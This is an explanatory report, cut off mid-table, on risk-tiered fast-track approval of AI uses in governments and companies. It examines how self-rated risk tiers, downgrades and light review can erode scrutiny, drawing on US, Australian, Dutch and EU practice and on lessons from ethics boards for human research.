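# Fast-track approval of AI uses and the erosion of risk review

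## How a fast-track approval pipeline for AI works

An organization uses a fast-track approval pipeline to decide which new uses of artificial intelligence (AI) to allow. It defines a few risk tiers in advance. A team that wants to use AI describes its plan on a form, and the answers determine the plan's tier and therefore how much scrutiny it gets. Plans in the lowest tiers go through a fast lane, where they are approved within hours or days with little or no human review. The rest go to full review, where people examine each plan individually and can require changes or reject it.

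The idea of matching scrutiny to risk is older than AI. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers who thought regulation had become a burden on industry wanted to spend limited resources on the worst risks and leave everyone else more freedom. Food-safety and financial regulators adopted it. The European Union's AI Act now applies it to AI, banning some uses, placing heavy obligations on high-risk systems and placing light or no obligations on the rest. Companies and government agencies run their own smaller versions. Whether their reviewers keep examining requests properly as the number grows depends a good deal on the details of each step.

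### One request from start to finish

Suppose a team in a government agency wants an assistant that searches the memos, manuals and draft reports on the agency's shared drive and uses a language model to answer employees' questions. This example is invented, but the approval steps in this section come from procedures that governments and companies have published.

| Step | Who acts | Record left |
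|---|---|---|
| Intake form | The team that wants the assistant | The submitted answers |
| Risk tier | The same team, or software that reads its answers | A rating, ideally with reasons |
| Fast lane or full review | An approving officer, or nobody; in full review also legal, privacy and security staff | An endorsement, a refusal or a request for changes |
| Conditions | Reviewers set them, the team carries them out | A list of conditions and test results |
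| Release | The team and a named owner | An entry in the register of AI uses |
| Monitoring | The owner, with reports from users | Error logs, complaints, audit samples |
| Re-review | The owner reports a change, the approving officer decides again | A revised form and a new rating |

At intake, a team filling in the State of Indiana's *AI Use Case Questionnaire* (2026) picks its software from an approved list, describes the intended use, estimates the number of users, ticks the domains involved (health, law enforcement, public benefits and so on) and classifies its data. Most answers are menu choices. One item is a yes-or-no affirmation that the agency has mechanisms for auditing the system. Every later step relies on these answers, which come from people who want the approval. The team may not even write the answers itself. The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *The State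 of Maryland's Responsible AI Policy Implementation Guidance* (2025) includes a tip to paste the template into Google's Gemini and have it generate the ticket, along with any questions the team should consider.

In Maryland, the team that submits an AI use also sets its first risk tier, using a matrix of definitions, data classes and examples. The document-search assistant is not among the examples. The closest one is an internal dashboard built on draft budget files, which Maryland places in the "limited-risk" tier. That tier seems right for the assistant if the shared drive holds only working papers. But if somebody once saved medical-leave letters there, the assistant processes confidential personal data, which the state associates with the high-risk tier. The correct rating therefore depends on what the drive contains, which the team may not fully know.

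Other governments calculate the tier. Australian federal agencies use the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), under which an officer rates the likelihood and consequence of each kind of harm, reads each risk level off a matrix, and takes the highest as the overall rating. An officer who is unsure between two ratings chooses the higher one, as in Maryland. New South Wales released a spreadsheet that would "automatically" determine the level of oversight, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. *Intake requests*, from the software vendor ServiceNow, describes a product that classifies the use from the form's answers.

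Whether a project's risk is rated before or after safeguards are counted affects how easily it can be fast-tracked. The Western Australian Government sends a self-assessed project to its advisory board if the risk left after safeguards is mid-range or higher (or if the project costs more than A$5 million or draws on a particular state fund). The Australian federal tool rates the risk before any new safeguards. A team that thinks highly of its own safeguards will therefore qualify for fast-track approval more easily under the Western Australian rule. An earlier federal draft also let officers count safeguards, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* on its 2024 pilot noted that this made subjective and inconsistent ratings more likely.

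Under the Australian federal rules, if every risk is low, the assessing officer may recommend ending the assessment there, and an approving officer checks the reasoning and endorses the use. If any risk is medium or higher, the assessing officer must complete a full assessment, drop the project, or change its scope until the rating is low. The document-search team could narrow its scope by keeping the personnel folders out of the index. That is a good outcome only if the team actually excludes the folders, rather than just changing the project's description.

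Some fast lanes have no approver. The consultancy BCG recommends a "self-service" lane in which the team follows standard practices and goes ahead without waiting, and the only record is an entry in the company's inventory. BCG thinks this lane could handle at least 75% of requests.

**Conditions and release.** Maryland requires limited-risk systems to disclose their use of AI and pass basic tests of fairness and accuracy. A high-risk system needs an impact assessment and may get approval only on certain conditions, such as running a trial first. Someone must record the use before or at release. Under the policy in the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, Australian agencies keep an internal register of covered uses and update it when a use's risk rating or accountable owner changes.

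**Monitoring.** Maryland advises agencies to track error rates, sample the system's outputs and give users a way to report problems, but it concentrates ongoing oversight on high-risk systems. If a fast-tracked search assistant exposes private information, the person who notices will probably be an employee, such as one who looks up the holiday schedule and gets a colleague's sick note. The response then depends on whether the employee has somewhere to report the problem and whether the recipient can move the case to full review, a step known as escalation.

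A re-review trigger is a defined change or event that cancels an approval until the use is reviewed again. Australian agencies must re-check an assessment after a material change in scope, usage or operation, and should watch for changes made by vendors. High-risk uses also get a review at least every 12 months, but lower-rated uses have no scheduled review. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating AI agents that organizations build in-house, lists new integrations, a different kind of deployment and wider data access as triggers. The proposal *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Anatomy Education* adds changes to the model version and to the "retrieval corpus", the set of documents a system searches.

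That last trigger is hard to apply to a document-search assistant, because its corpus changes whenever anyone saves a file, so someone has to decide which additions count. Software can only partly help. ServiceNow's product, for example, re-rates a use automatically, but only when someone updates the answers on the form.

### The case for sorting requests by risk

The basic argument for a fast track is that it frees reviewers' time for riskier requests. If reviewers have 100 hours a month and receive 50 requests, they can spend two hours on each. If they instead fast-track 40 of them at fifteen minutes each, they can spend nine hours on each of the remaining ten without extra staff. But if two of the 40 were risky after all, those two each got fifteen minutes of review instead of two hours.

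There is decent evidence that case-by-case review is slow. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* describes an attempt to introduce software that detects spinal fractures at five British hospitals. Each hospital had a single contact for information governance, the office that checks the handling of patient data, and often nobody covered when that person was on leave or sick. One hospital spent 12 months corresponding about where research ended and clinical service began, then raised concerns about indemnity and procurement that no other site had raised, and withdrew. In the Australian pilot, the short assessment could take under five working days for low-risk uses, but none of the 14 uses that went further had every section completed within the pilot period of about three months. Legal teams usually needed several weeks or more for their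 part alone. According to the Australian Government's AI plan, on the Digital Transformation Agency's website, agencies duplicate one another's risk and security assessments, which discourages adoption.

None of this shows that easy cases crowd out hard ones, and the fracture detector was a hard case. The crowding claim comes mostly from consultancies, which sell advice on the subject. BCG asserts that low-risk requests take attention away from high-risk projects. For *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026), BCG's consultants held about 20 interviews across ten countries. A German official described "exquisitely governing very basic, low-risk AI use cases", and an Australian official counted 71 points at which different teams ask for the same or nearly the same information. Bain, another consultancy, puts part of the blame on timing, saying that risk staff who see a project only at the final sign-off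 tend to be cautious.

The other half of the argument is that slow review drives people to use tools that nobody has reviewed ("shadow AI"). The figures come from surveys by firms with a stake in the issue, which EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) collected. OneTrust, which sells governance software, surveyed 1,200 business decision-makers, and 33% had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools did not arrive fast enough. The consultancy EY surveyed 202 senior AI executives, of whom 98% reported formal governance policies and 47% said their organization had bypassed its process for an urgent deployment.

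Both surveys report executives' impressions, and neither compares organizations that sort by risk with organizations that do not. The bypassing in the EY result is a reason to make the legitimate route faster, but managers who will skip review to meet a deadline may also pressure whoever picks the tier. Tiering still looks like the right response when requests are growing and the number of reviewers is fixed. How much it helps depends on how often the low ratings are correct, which neither survey measures.

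### What makes a review meaningful

A review is meaningful if its outcome depends on the case, the reviewer can say no, and it catches known problems. Mere box-ticking means that people complete every step, but the result hardly depends on the case.

An organization can check each part of the definition. To see whether the outcome depends on the case, it can give reviewers two versions of the document-search request, one with the personnel folders in the index and one without, and compare the decisions. The power to refuse depends partly on formal authority. Nexacu's *AI risk assessment template*, a vendor document, says bluntly that an assessment must be able to return the answer "not here". But authority is little use to someone who cannot judge the case. *Risk Tiering AI Use Case* (Kaganovich and Chuvakin, 2026), written for Google Cloud's customers, argues that a person who clicks "OK"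 on AI outputs without the competence and time to assess them is not overseeing anything. The same applies to people who approve AI uses. To check directly whether reviewers catch known problems, the organization can use a seeded test case, a deliberately flawed submission slipped in among the real ones.

Organizations more often measure whether people like the process than whether it works. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* makes this criticism of a pilot at institutional review boards (IRBs), the US committees that review research on human subjects before it starts. The pilot added questions about AI and reported how easy reviewers found the assessment, but it did not establish whether the questions changed any decision or protected participants better.

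The Australian pilot did somewhat better. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports that approvers asked for more information in 50% of survey responses and that the assessment led to changes in the project in 41%, so the process was not a pure formality. But these figures come from 23 surveys of agencies that had volunteered. The pilot also examined how officers completed the assessments rather than what they wrote in them, so it is unknown whether the approvers would have caught a bad case.

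A high approval rate is a popular warning sign of careless review, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 2% of the requests in a fast lane deserve refusal. A perfect reviewer approves 98% of requests, and a reviewer who never refuses approves 100%. With 50 requests a month, the two differ by one refusal on average. In about 36% of months (0.98 to the 50th power), no bad request arrives and both approve everything. Approval rates also rise for a good reason when teams learn the rules and fix their plans before they submit.

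A short review time is similarly ambiguous. An officer who knows the standard set-up for a search assistant may need only ten minutes to confirm that a new one matches it. A long review doesn't necessarily mean that anyone examined the software closely, either. The hospital that withdrew from the fracture project had spent 12 months corresponding about the line between research and clinical service. Review times are informative when combined with other evidence, such as the share of seeded flaws that reviewers catch, or when they fall suddenly while requests stay as complicated as before.

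### Three kinds of erosion

Scrutiny can decay in a pipeline in three ways, and the document-search assistant could fall to any of them.

Risky cases can enter the fast lane through under-classification, where a use is put in a lower tier than its real risk warrants. This happens to the assistant when the team ticks "internal use only", unaware of the medical-leave letters. No one has to be dishonest for this to happen, and careful work in full review cannot correct it because the case never gets there. The Digital Transformation Agency suspected some under-classification in its own pilot, where only two of the 43 assessed uses had a high rating. One possible reason it listed was that staff unfamiliar with AI had rated elevated risks as low. Participants said the officers filling in the form "don't know what they don't know". The agency also gave innocent explanations, including that cautious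 agencies had started with easy projects. An independent second rating of a sample of the low-rated uses could show whether staff had underrated the risks.

Reviewers can look less closely even when the tier is right and the rules haven't changed. For example, an approving officer who has endorsed thirty search assistants without incident may stop opening the section on data. The file still has the same form, signature and register entry as when the officer read every page. Seeded test cases are useful because the paperwork doesn't show how closely the officer looked.

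The boundary of the fast lane can also move outward, so that some uses no longer need the full review they once did. BCG recommends this. It would reserve expert review for 5% to 15% of applications and expects the number to decline as companies build up proven safeguards. It gives the example of a company that extends an approved customer-service chatbot to a new product line, with one small added capability, after only a quick check. In the same way, an approved search assistant could start to draft replies to the questions it answers, and later to send them. Moving the boundary may be sound, since a long run of harmless search assistants is some evidence that the next one will be harmless, though it is much weaker evidence about an assistant that sends email. Risk review erodes when the boundary moves further than the evidence supports. Second ratings and seeded test cases would not reveal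 this erosion, because they are scored against the current rules, which the raters and reviewers would all be applying correctly.

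## How a new AI use gets its risk rating, and how ratings go wrong

Most rules for turning form answers into a risk tier depend on the tool's subject area and how much its output counts when people decide something. A tool for hiring, policing or medical care is initially presumed risky, while a tool for booking meeting rooms is not. Within hiring, a program that ranks applicants needs close review, but one that only sorts their applications by date does not. A form can record the subject area with a tick box, but the weight of the output is much harder to capture, which causes many of the errors in ratings.

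### From form answers to a tier

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which sets special duties for one tier of uses, called "high-impact". A use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Fifteen categories of use are presumed to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, identification of criminal suspects, eligibility for federal benefits and the hiring of federal staff. An official who decides that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the chief AI officer can reverse that decision at any time.

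The memo requires high-impact uses to have testing before release, monitoring, trained operators, human oversight, an impact assessment checked by someone outside the development team and, where appropriate, a way to appeal. It requires none of these for other uses.

The document-search assistant's rating can depend on the second test, and so on how staff use its answers. Suppose the agency grants housing loans, and caseworkers start asking the assistant whether an applicant qualifies. Loans are on the list, so the presumption applies. If the caseworkers open the manual page that the assistant cites and decide for themselves, its answer is arguably one input among several. But if they paste the answer into the decision letter, it is a principal basis for the decision. The team fills in the form before release, when it can only guess how caseworkers will use the answers.

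Agencies also apply the test through different procedures. According to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*, a working group at the Department of Energy wrote a checklist, the Department of Labor uses an impact assessment form, and the Department of Transportation has a committee on safety, rights and security that advises its chief data and AI officer. Two agencies could easily rate the same product differently without either breaking a rule.

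### Where the errors come from

Vague questions are the most visible source of error. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analyzed the 2025 federal inventory of AI uses, told FedScoop that many agencies relied on the "principal basis" wording when they rated a presumed high-impact use lower. Wirtschafter calls the test "extremely narrow as a definition" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, because officials can answer that more easily. M-25-21 partly supports this view. Its section on how risks arise includes AI that "merely informs" a decision, though the definition of high-impact will often exclude such AI.

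Sometimes the question is clear but the team doesn't know the answer. The team with the shared drive doesn't know about the medical-leave letters. A team that buys a product may not know what data the vendor trained it on or how often it errs. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", a team that doesn't know has to pick one, and the file shows a definite answer that nobody had grounds to give. Adding a "don't know" option that counts as the riskier answer would be an easy fix, though it would send more cases to full review.

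Self-interest influences borderline answers, because a lower tier can save a team weeks and the team can often get it without lying. "The assistant supports caseworkers" and "caseworkers rely on the assistant" may both fairly describe the same tool. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that whenever duties rise with the assessed risk, organizations gain by reducing their formal exposure to the rules, for instance by splitting a system into modules that each stay under the threshold. Paz bases this argument on the theory of complex systems and offers no data on how often it happens.

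Finally, a rating that was correct when assigned can later become wrong. M-25-21 defines a "significant modification" as one that alters a system's impact so much that earlier evaluations become misleading. A change in the context or purpose of use can qualify even if the software stays the same. But the memo makes reassessment after such a change part of the impact assessment, which only high-impact uses need. If caseworkers gradually come to base their decisions on an assistant with a low rating, there is no impact assessment to update. The next scheduled chance to notice the change is the annual inventory.

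### A worked example with 1,000 requests

It is easy to miss how small error rates add up. Suppose an organization gets 1,000 requests, of which 50 need full review. Its form catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly escalates 10% of the other 950. It therefore misses 5 requests that need full review and escalates 95 that don't.

Full review then receives 140 cases, 45 risky and 95 harmless. The fast lane receives 860, of which 5 are risky. That is a good result by most standards. Fewer than 0.6% of the fast-lane cases are in the wrong place, and a second rater would have to read about 170 files to find a risky one. But about two out of three cases in full review didn't need to be there.

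| Scenario | Requests | Full review | Fast lane | Risky uses in the fast lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 140 | 860 | 5 |
| Ten times the volume | 10,000 | 1,400 | 8,600 | 50 |
| Catch rate falls to 70% | 1,000 | 130 | 870 | 15 |
| Both | 10,000 | 1,300 | 8,700 | 150 |
| Broader question (catches 98%, wrongly escalates 30%) | 1,000 | 334 | 666 | 1 |

If volume rises tenfold and the form stays exactly as accurate, 50 risky uses go through the fast lane instead of 5. A report that gives only percentages will show no change, but ten times as many people may be affected. Full review now gets 1,400 cases instead of 140. If the same reviewers take all of them, each case gets a tenth of the time it used to. If they review as thoroughly as before, they finish 140 and leave 1,260 in the queue, about 405 of them risky. Managers facing that queue will be tempted to narrow the form's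 questions so that fewer cases escalate.

Now suppose volume stays at 1,000, but the catch rate drops to 70% because teams have learned which answers lead to full review. The fast lane gets 15 risky uses, three times as many as before, and full review gets 130 cases instead of 140. If teams also adjusted their answers on harmless projects, and wrong escalations fell from 10% to 4%, full review would get only 73 cases, about half the original load. In both cases, an organization that tracks only its backlog would see an improvement, even though 15 risky uses went through the fast lane.

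A broader question such as Friedler's has the opposite effect. If it catches 98% of the risky uses but wrongly escalates 30% of the rest, one risky use is missed instead of five, and full review gets 334 cases instead of 140. Catching those four extra risky uses takes 194 more reviews, or nearly 50 each. The extra reviews may be worthwhile if a missed case could lead to someone losing their home, but they probably aren't if the worst outcome is an awkward email.

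All these rates are assumptions. The closest real measurements are of researchers classifying their own studies for ethics boards, not teams filling in AI forms. The example also leaves out uses that become risky after approval, which could easily outnumber those misrated at intake. If 2% of the 855 correctly rated fast-lane uses became risky within a year, that would add 17 risky uses to the 5 missed at intake.

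### What Dutch auditors found

In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, studied self-rating by asking 70 organizations for an inventory of their AI systems and interviewing 11 of them in depth. Its report, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, counts 433 systems that the organizations were using or had used, 167 of them experimental. The organizations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, yet they classified most of their systems as "minimal risk". If both figures cover the same 433 systems, organizations must have given some systems the lowest rating without having done this weighing.

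For 35% of the systems in use, the organizations also didn't know whether the system was meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set a goal for it. Officials who don't know whether a system works are poorly placed to judge how much harm it could do.

Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, attributed the weakness to organizations rating their own AI systems. "There's an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk", Irrgang said, because the organization then avoids some of the requirements. Irrgang called for some form of oversight and control over the ratings.

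The auditors did not re-rate the systems, so the study does not show how many were rated too low. Many of the low ratings may well be right, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, such as transcribing speech or anonymizing documents. The EU's duties for high-risk systems had also not yet taken effect, so most of the benefit of a low rating was still to come. But outsiders had little chance to check the ratings because only 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register.

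Most later Dutch figures concern that register, which held 1,000 algorithms by September 2025, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from the interior ministry to parliament. This number can't be compared with the 433 AI systems because the register covers algorithms in general. PONT Data&Privacy's *Room letter with cabinet response to report AI and Algorithm Risks Netherlands* (2025) reports that a few weeks earlier the cabinet had conceded that too few AI systems were being registered for adequate oversight of high-risk applications. The economics ministry, the Ministerie van EZ, wanted all its organizations to finish their inventories and publish every high-risk AI system by the end of 2025.

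CTIVD, the committee that oversees the intelligence services, reported in *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (September 2026) that both services were also developing and applying AI faster than they were introducing the frameworks, safeguards and staff training for it. None of these documents repeats the 2024 count, so they don't show whether the share of systems without a risk assessment has fallen.

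### What the US inventory shows

The US government publishes far more data about its ratings. Its 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses outside the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and agencies rated 445 of them high-impact.

News reports differ on how fast the total grew. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. FedScoop gives nearly 70%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Both outlets use the same 2025 total, so the difference comes from the 2024 figure, probably because one used an early version of the 2024 inventory and the other a later version with more entries.

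Neither rate measures growth in actual use very well. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research and development projects and that its work had not changed in any major way. Without NASA, the growth is about 83% from the lower starting point and about 51% from the higher one.

The same change affects the share of risky uses. High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, whereas about 16% of the 2024 inventory fell into the two categories that the Biden administration used for riskier AI. NASA's new reporting accounts for a bit under half of this drop, because its 425 entries include only one high-impact use, and without them the 2025 share is about 14%. The rest comes from the new definition, the different mix of uses and any real increase in leniency by agencies, but there is no way to tell from the totals how much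 each contributed.

A better place to look for leniency is the group of 110 uses that agencies placed in a presumed category and then rated as not high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a recount from the government's own data file, counts these separately from the 445. If all 445 also came from presumed categories, agencies rated about one in five presumed uses as not high-impact. The share is higher if some of the 445 came from elsewhere. The categories are broad and exceptions are expected under the memo, so one in five isn't alarming in itself. But the count alone can't show whether the agencies' reasons were good. Many argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

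Agencies also differ widely in how often they rate uses high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave that rating to 215 of its 367 uses, while the Department of Health and Human Services gave it to 2 of 447. Veterans Affairs treats patients in its own hospitals, which explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

### Downgrades before the April 2026 deadline

M-25-21 gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact AI uses or end those uses. An agency with an unfinished assessment therefore had a strong reason to reconsider the use's rating. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

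The Environmental Protection Agency had rated an AI tool for managing records as high-impact, but it dropped that rating. The Department of Energy did the same for two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio. It did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. Veterans Affairs kept its ratings but moved four high-impact uses from "deployed" back to "pre-deployment" or retired them, which also exempted them from the safeguards. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted an updated inventory.

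A downgrade may be a correction, even when its timing looks bad. In the 1,000-request example, 95 of the 140 cases in full review were there by mistake, so an accurate recheck would produce mostly downgrades. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is a plausible case. It drafts emails and summarizes documents for office workers, and its output is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Somebody at Oak Ridge may have chosen the higher rating out of caution, and the deadline may have been the first reason to check it. Copilot Studio is harder to judge because people use it to build their own AI assistants, and the risk depends on what they build. A single rating for the whole tool is unlikely to be right for every assistant.

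NASA first identified three AI uses as potentially high-impact and then decided, "after thorough assessment", that they did not meet the criteria. All of its uses had gone through an impact assessment, so NASA assessed the three before lowering their rating.

An outsider would need to know what the official learned between the first and second ratings to tell a correction from an evasion. A good record would describe how staff actually use the output and identify which earlier answer was wrong. Evidence of ratings moving in both directions would also help, since a real re-examination should find some uses that deserve a higher tier. FedScoop reported downgrades, withdrawals and retirements and mentioned no upgrades, though it would be odd for an agency to publicize an upgrade just before a compliance deadline. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of each decision to set aside the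 presumption, with its justification.

An agency that accepts the high-impact rating but can't meet a requirement can seek a waiver. The chief AI officer must personally find, in writing, that the requirement would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and recertify it every year. Agencies have hardly used waivers. When FedScoop reviewed roughly 20 agencies' compliance plans in 2025, no agency had confirmed granting one. In April 2026 it found one in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had waived the tool's independent review, which the memo didn't require because the department had rated the tool as not high-impact.

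The rules give agencies a reason to downgrade a use's risk rating rather than waive the requirements. An ordinary official can make a downgrade, which lifts all the requirements and stands until someone objects. A waiver usually lifts only some of them, needs the chief AI officer's own decision and has to be renewed. Pilots of limited scale and duration are also exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. A low number of waivers is therefore poor evidence that agencies are meeting the requirements.

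A high rating also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards exist. In the consolidated inventory, AI Analytics found that about 71% of the safeguard fields for the 445 high-impact uses were blank and that only 16 uses had an established appeal process. A blank field may just mean that the agency hasn't reported its work or hasn't released the system yet. Veterans Affairs, for instance, had deployed only 90 of its high-impact uses when it filled in their safeguard fields in its own updated inventory.

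### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the provider decides whether an AI system escapes the high-risk tier. The provider is, roughly, the organization that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement, border control and access to essential services. Under Article 6(3), a provider may exempt a listed system that meets at least one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples for each:

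- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing scanned visa documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of human work that is already complete, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistent grading by a teacher, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
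- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions that a benefits official will need.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, health or performance at work.

A document-search assistant in a benefits office could be exempt under the last condition, since searching and indexing are standard examples of preparatory tasks. It would lose the exemption if it recommended whether to grant a particular claim. A small change to the software's instructions may be enough to make it do this, and the provider has to notice that the change affects the exemption.

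The draft guidelines close some loopholes. A provider can't lower the rating just by adding a human who approves the output. A provider who splits a system into harmless-looking modules must rate the combination, which answers Paz's worry, at least on paper. The rating follows the system's intended purpose, and the European Commission would look for that purpose in the advertising and technical documents as well as the terms of service. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms won't help a provider whose sales material promotes them. A customer who uses a low-risk product for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

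The four conditions are based on the kind of task the system performs, which is easier to check than how much its output affects decisions. But the draft has no separate test of whether the system is dangerous, and it allows for the possibility that a qualifying system still poses some risk. For example, software that files visa documents can put a key piece of evidence in the wrong folder, and an official may then decide the case without seeing it.

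In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so there is no record yet of how providers use the exemption once the rules bind them. Systems already on the market before the December 2027 date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

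Under the amended Act, a provider who claims the exemption must still document the assessment before release and register the system in a public EU database. National authorities can request the assessment, order corrections, and fine a provider who misclassified a system to get around the rules.

The amendment shortened the registration form by removing the list of member states where the system is available and the short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption. The public entry still names the condition the provider relies on, but the provider no longer has to explain there why the condition fits. The EU's lawmakers describe this as a better balance that leaves protection intact. They have a point, in that the full reasoning is still in the provider's files and a two-line public summary might not have revealed much.

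Legal scholars had doubts about the exemption before the change. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites Martin Ebers's criticism that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny, and Sandra Wachter's argument that industry lobbying produced broad exceptions in Article 6(3). Providers can be fined, which gives them a reason to be careful that the Dutch organizations in the 2024 audit lacked, but how strong a reason depends on how often authorities check. The database no longer includes the grounds for an exemption, so an authority that wants to know why a provider exempted a recruitment tool has to request the file, and it will have less information for deciding which files to request.

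## What ethics boards for human research show about tiered review

Universities and hospitals in the United States have sorted proposed studies by risk for decades, and researchers have tested the results more thoroughly than they have yet tested risk ratings for AI. Institutional review boards (IRBs) oversee the sorting under the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects.

### Three routes to approval

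The Common Rule relies heavily on the term "minimal risk", which means roughly the risk people face in daily life or at a routine checkup. A study above that level goes to the full board, which meets to discuss it and vote. A minimal-risk study can get expedited review, in which a single reviewer may approve it. Some minimal-risk studies, including many surveys and classroom studies, fit a listed category that exempts them from most of the rule's requirements. *IRB Levels of Review*, from Teachers College, Columbia University, gives the examples of a drug study for the full board, an analysis of voice recordings for expedited review and educational tests for exemption.

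A reviewer on the lighter review routes can approve a study alone but can't reject one. At the University of the District of Columbia, for instance, only the full board can turn a study down. This protects researchers from a single hostile reviewer, but it also makes rejecting a study more work than approving it.

The exempt route is the closest match to a fast lane for AI, and the Common Rule doesn't specify who decides that a study is exempt. HHS, the US health department, recommends that researchers not make this decision alone, because they have a potential conflict of interest and often lack detailed knowledge of the regulations. But HHS does not forbid it, so an institution could let researchers fill in a yes-or-no checklist or web form, file it and start work at once, provided that the method leads to correct decisions. HHS also advises institutions to record which exempt category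 they applied, so that auditors can check it.

Institutions have used this freedom differently. The University of Nevada, Reno's *566. Exempt Review and Approval* allows only qualified research-integrity staff and IRB members to review exempt studies, and bars anyone from reviewing a project in which they have a conflict of interest. Purdue University allows its IRB to design a form of self-rating with safeguards, but doesn't let investigators decide "entirely independently."

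### An automated exemption form

In 2014 the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal research money, began testing whether investigators could rate their own studies with an online form. The developers of this "wizard" based it on flowcharts from OHRP, the HHS office that oversees IRBs. The flowcharts include questions such as whether a study collects information about living people and whether the researchers interact with them.

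Ten universities ran 542 studies through the wizard and had their IRBs review the same studies independently. The developers describe the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*. Investigators needed less than 15 minutes on average, but the wizard fully processed only 264 of the studies, just under half. It flagged roughly 30% because they involved children or prisoners, researchers studying their own students or patients, or other features that might need a closer look. It flagged another 120, more than a fifth, because the answers suggested that investigators describing their own work were struggling with the definitions of "research" and "human subjects".

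The wizard and the IRB agreed on 81% of the 264 studies, which leaves about 50 disagreements. The developers argue that agreement might have been as high as 94%, discounting at least 10 cases in which a university applied stricter criteria than the federal rules required and up to 23 in which investigators misunderstood the exempt categories. Discounting the 10 is fair, because the wizard was applying the federal rules. The 23 should count against the wizard, since a self-service form has to work for people who misunderstand the categories. Discounting only the 10 puts agreement at about 85%.

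An agreement rate also doesn't distinguish dangerous errors from wasteful ones. In the 10 cases with stricter local criteria, the wizard was more lenient than the IRB. The developers don't say whether it was more lenient or stricter in the other 40 or so disagreements. If the wizard wrongly exempted all 40, 15% of the studies it processed could have started without a review they needed. If it wrongly sent all 40 to the IRB, it wasted some time but put nobody at risk.

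The developers found one dangerous gap in the wizard, which screened poorly for sensitive information, such as reports of crime or drug use, in studies that collected potentially identifiable data. An interview study about drug use may look like any other interview study on a form, but participants could lose their jobs if the data leaked. An intake form could miss the medical-leave letters on the AI team's shared drive in the same way.

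The developers then narrowed the wizard to surveys, interviews, classroom research and existing data. They added questions that send a study to the IRB if it collects identifiers along with information on topics such as drug use, mental illness, immigration status or personal finances. They also moved the disqualifying questions to the front. In a live demonstration, an investigator learned in under four minutes that a project was not eligible.

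Temple University's *IRB Wizard* lists Harvard, New York University and the University of Michigan among the participants in a second comparison with human reviewers. Temple's investigators got an unofficial answer from the wizard and then submitted their studies to the IRB as usual, so a wrong answer did no harm. An organization could test an AI intake form in the same way before using it to make decisions.

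### How often exemptions are wrong

The wizard's agreement with an IRB is good evidence only if the IRB is right. Both also depend on what the investigator tells them. If the investigator forgets to mention that the interviews will cover drug use, both may exempt the study, and the error counts as an agreement.

Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, used a better standard, the federal decision charts. They worked out from the charts the correct review route for each of 313 protocols (written study plans) that IRBs had approved, then compared it with the route the study had actually taken.

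| Route taken | Protocols | Matched the federal charts |
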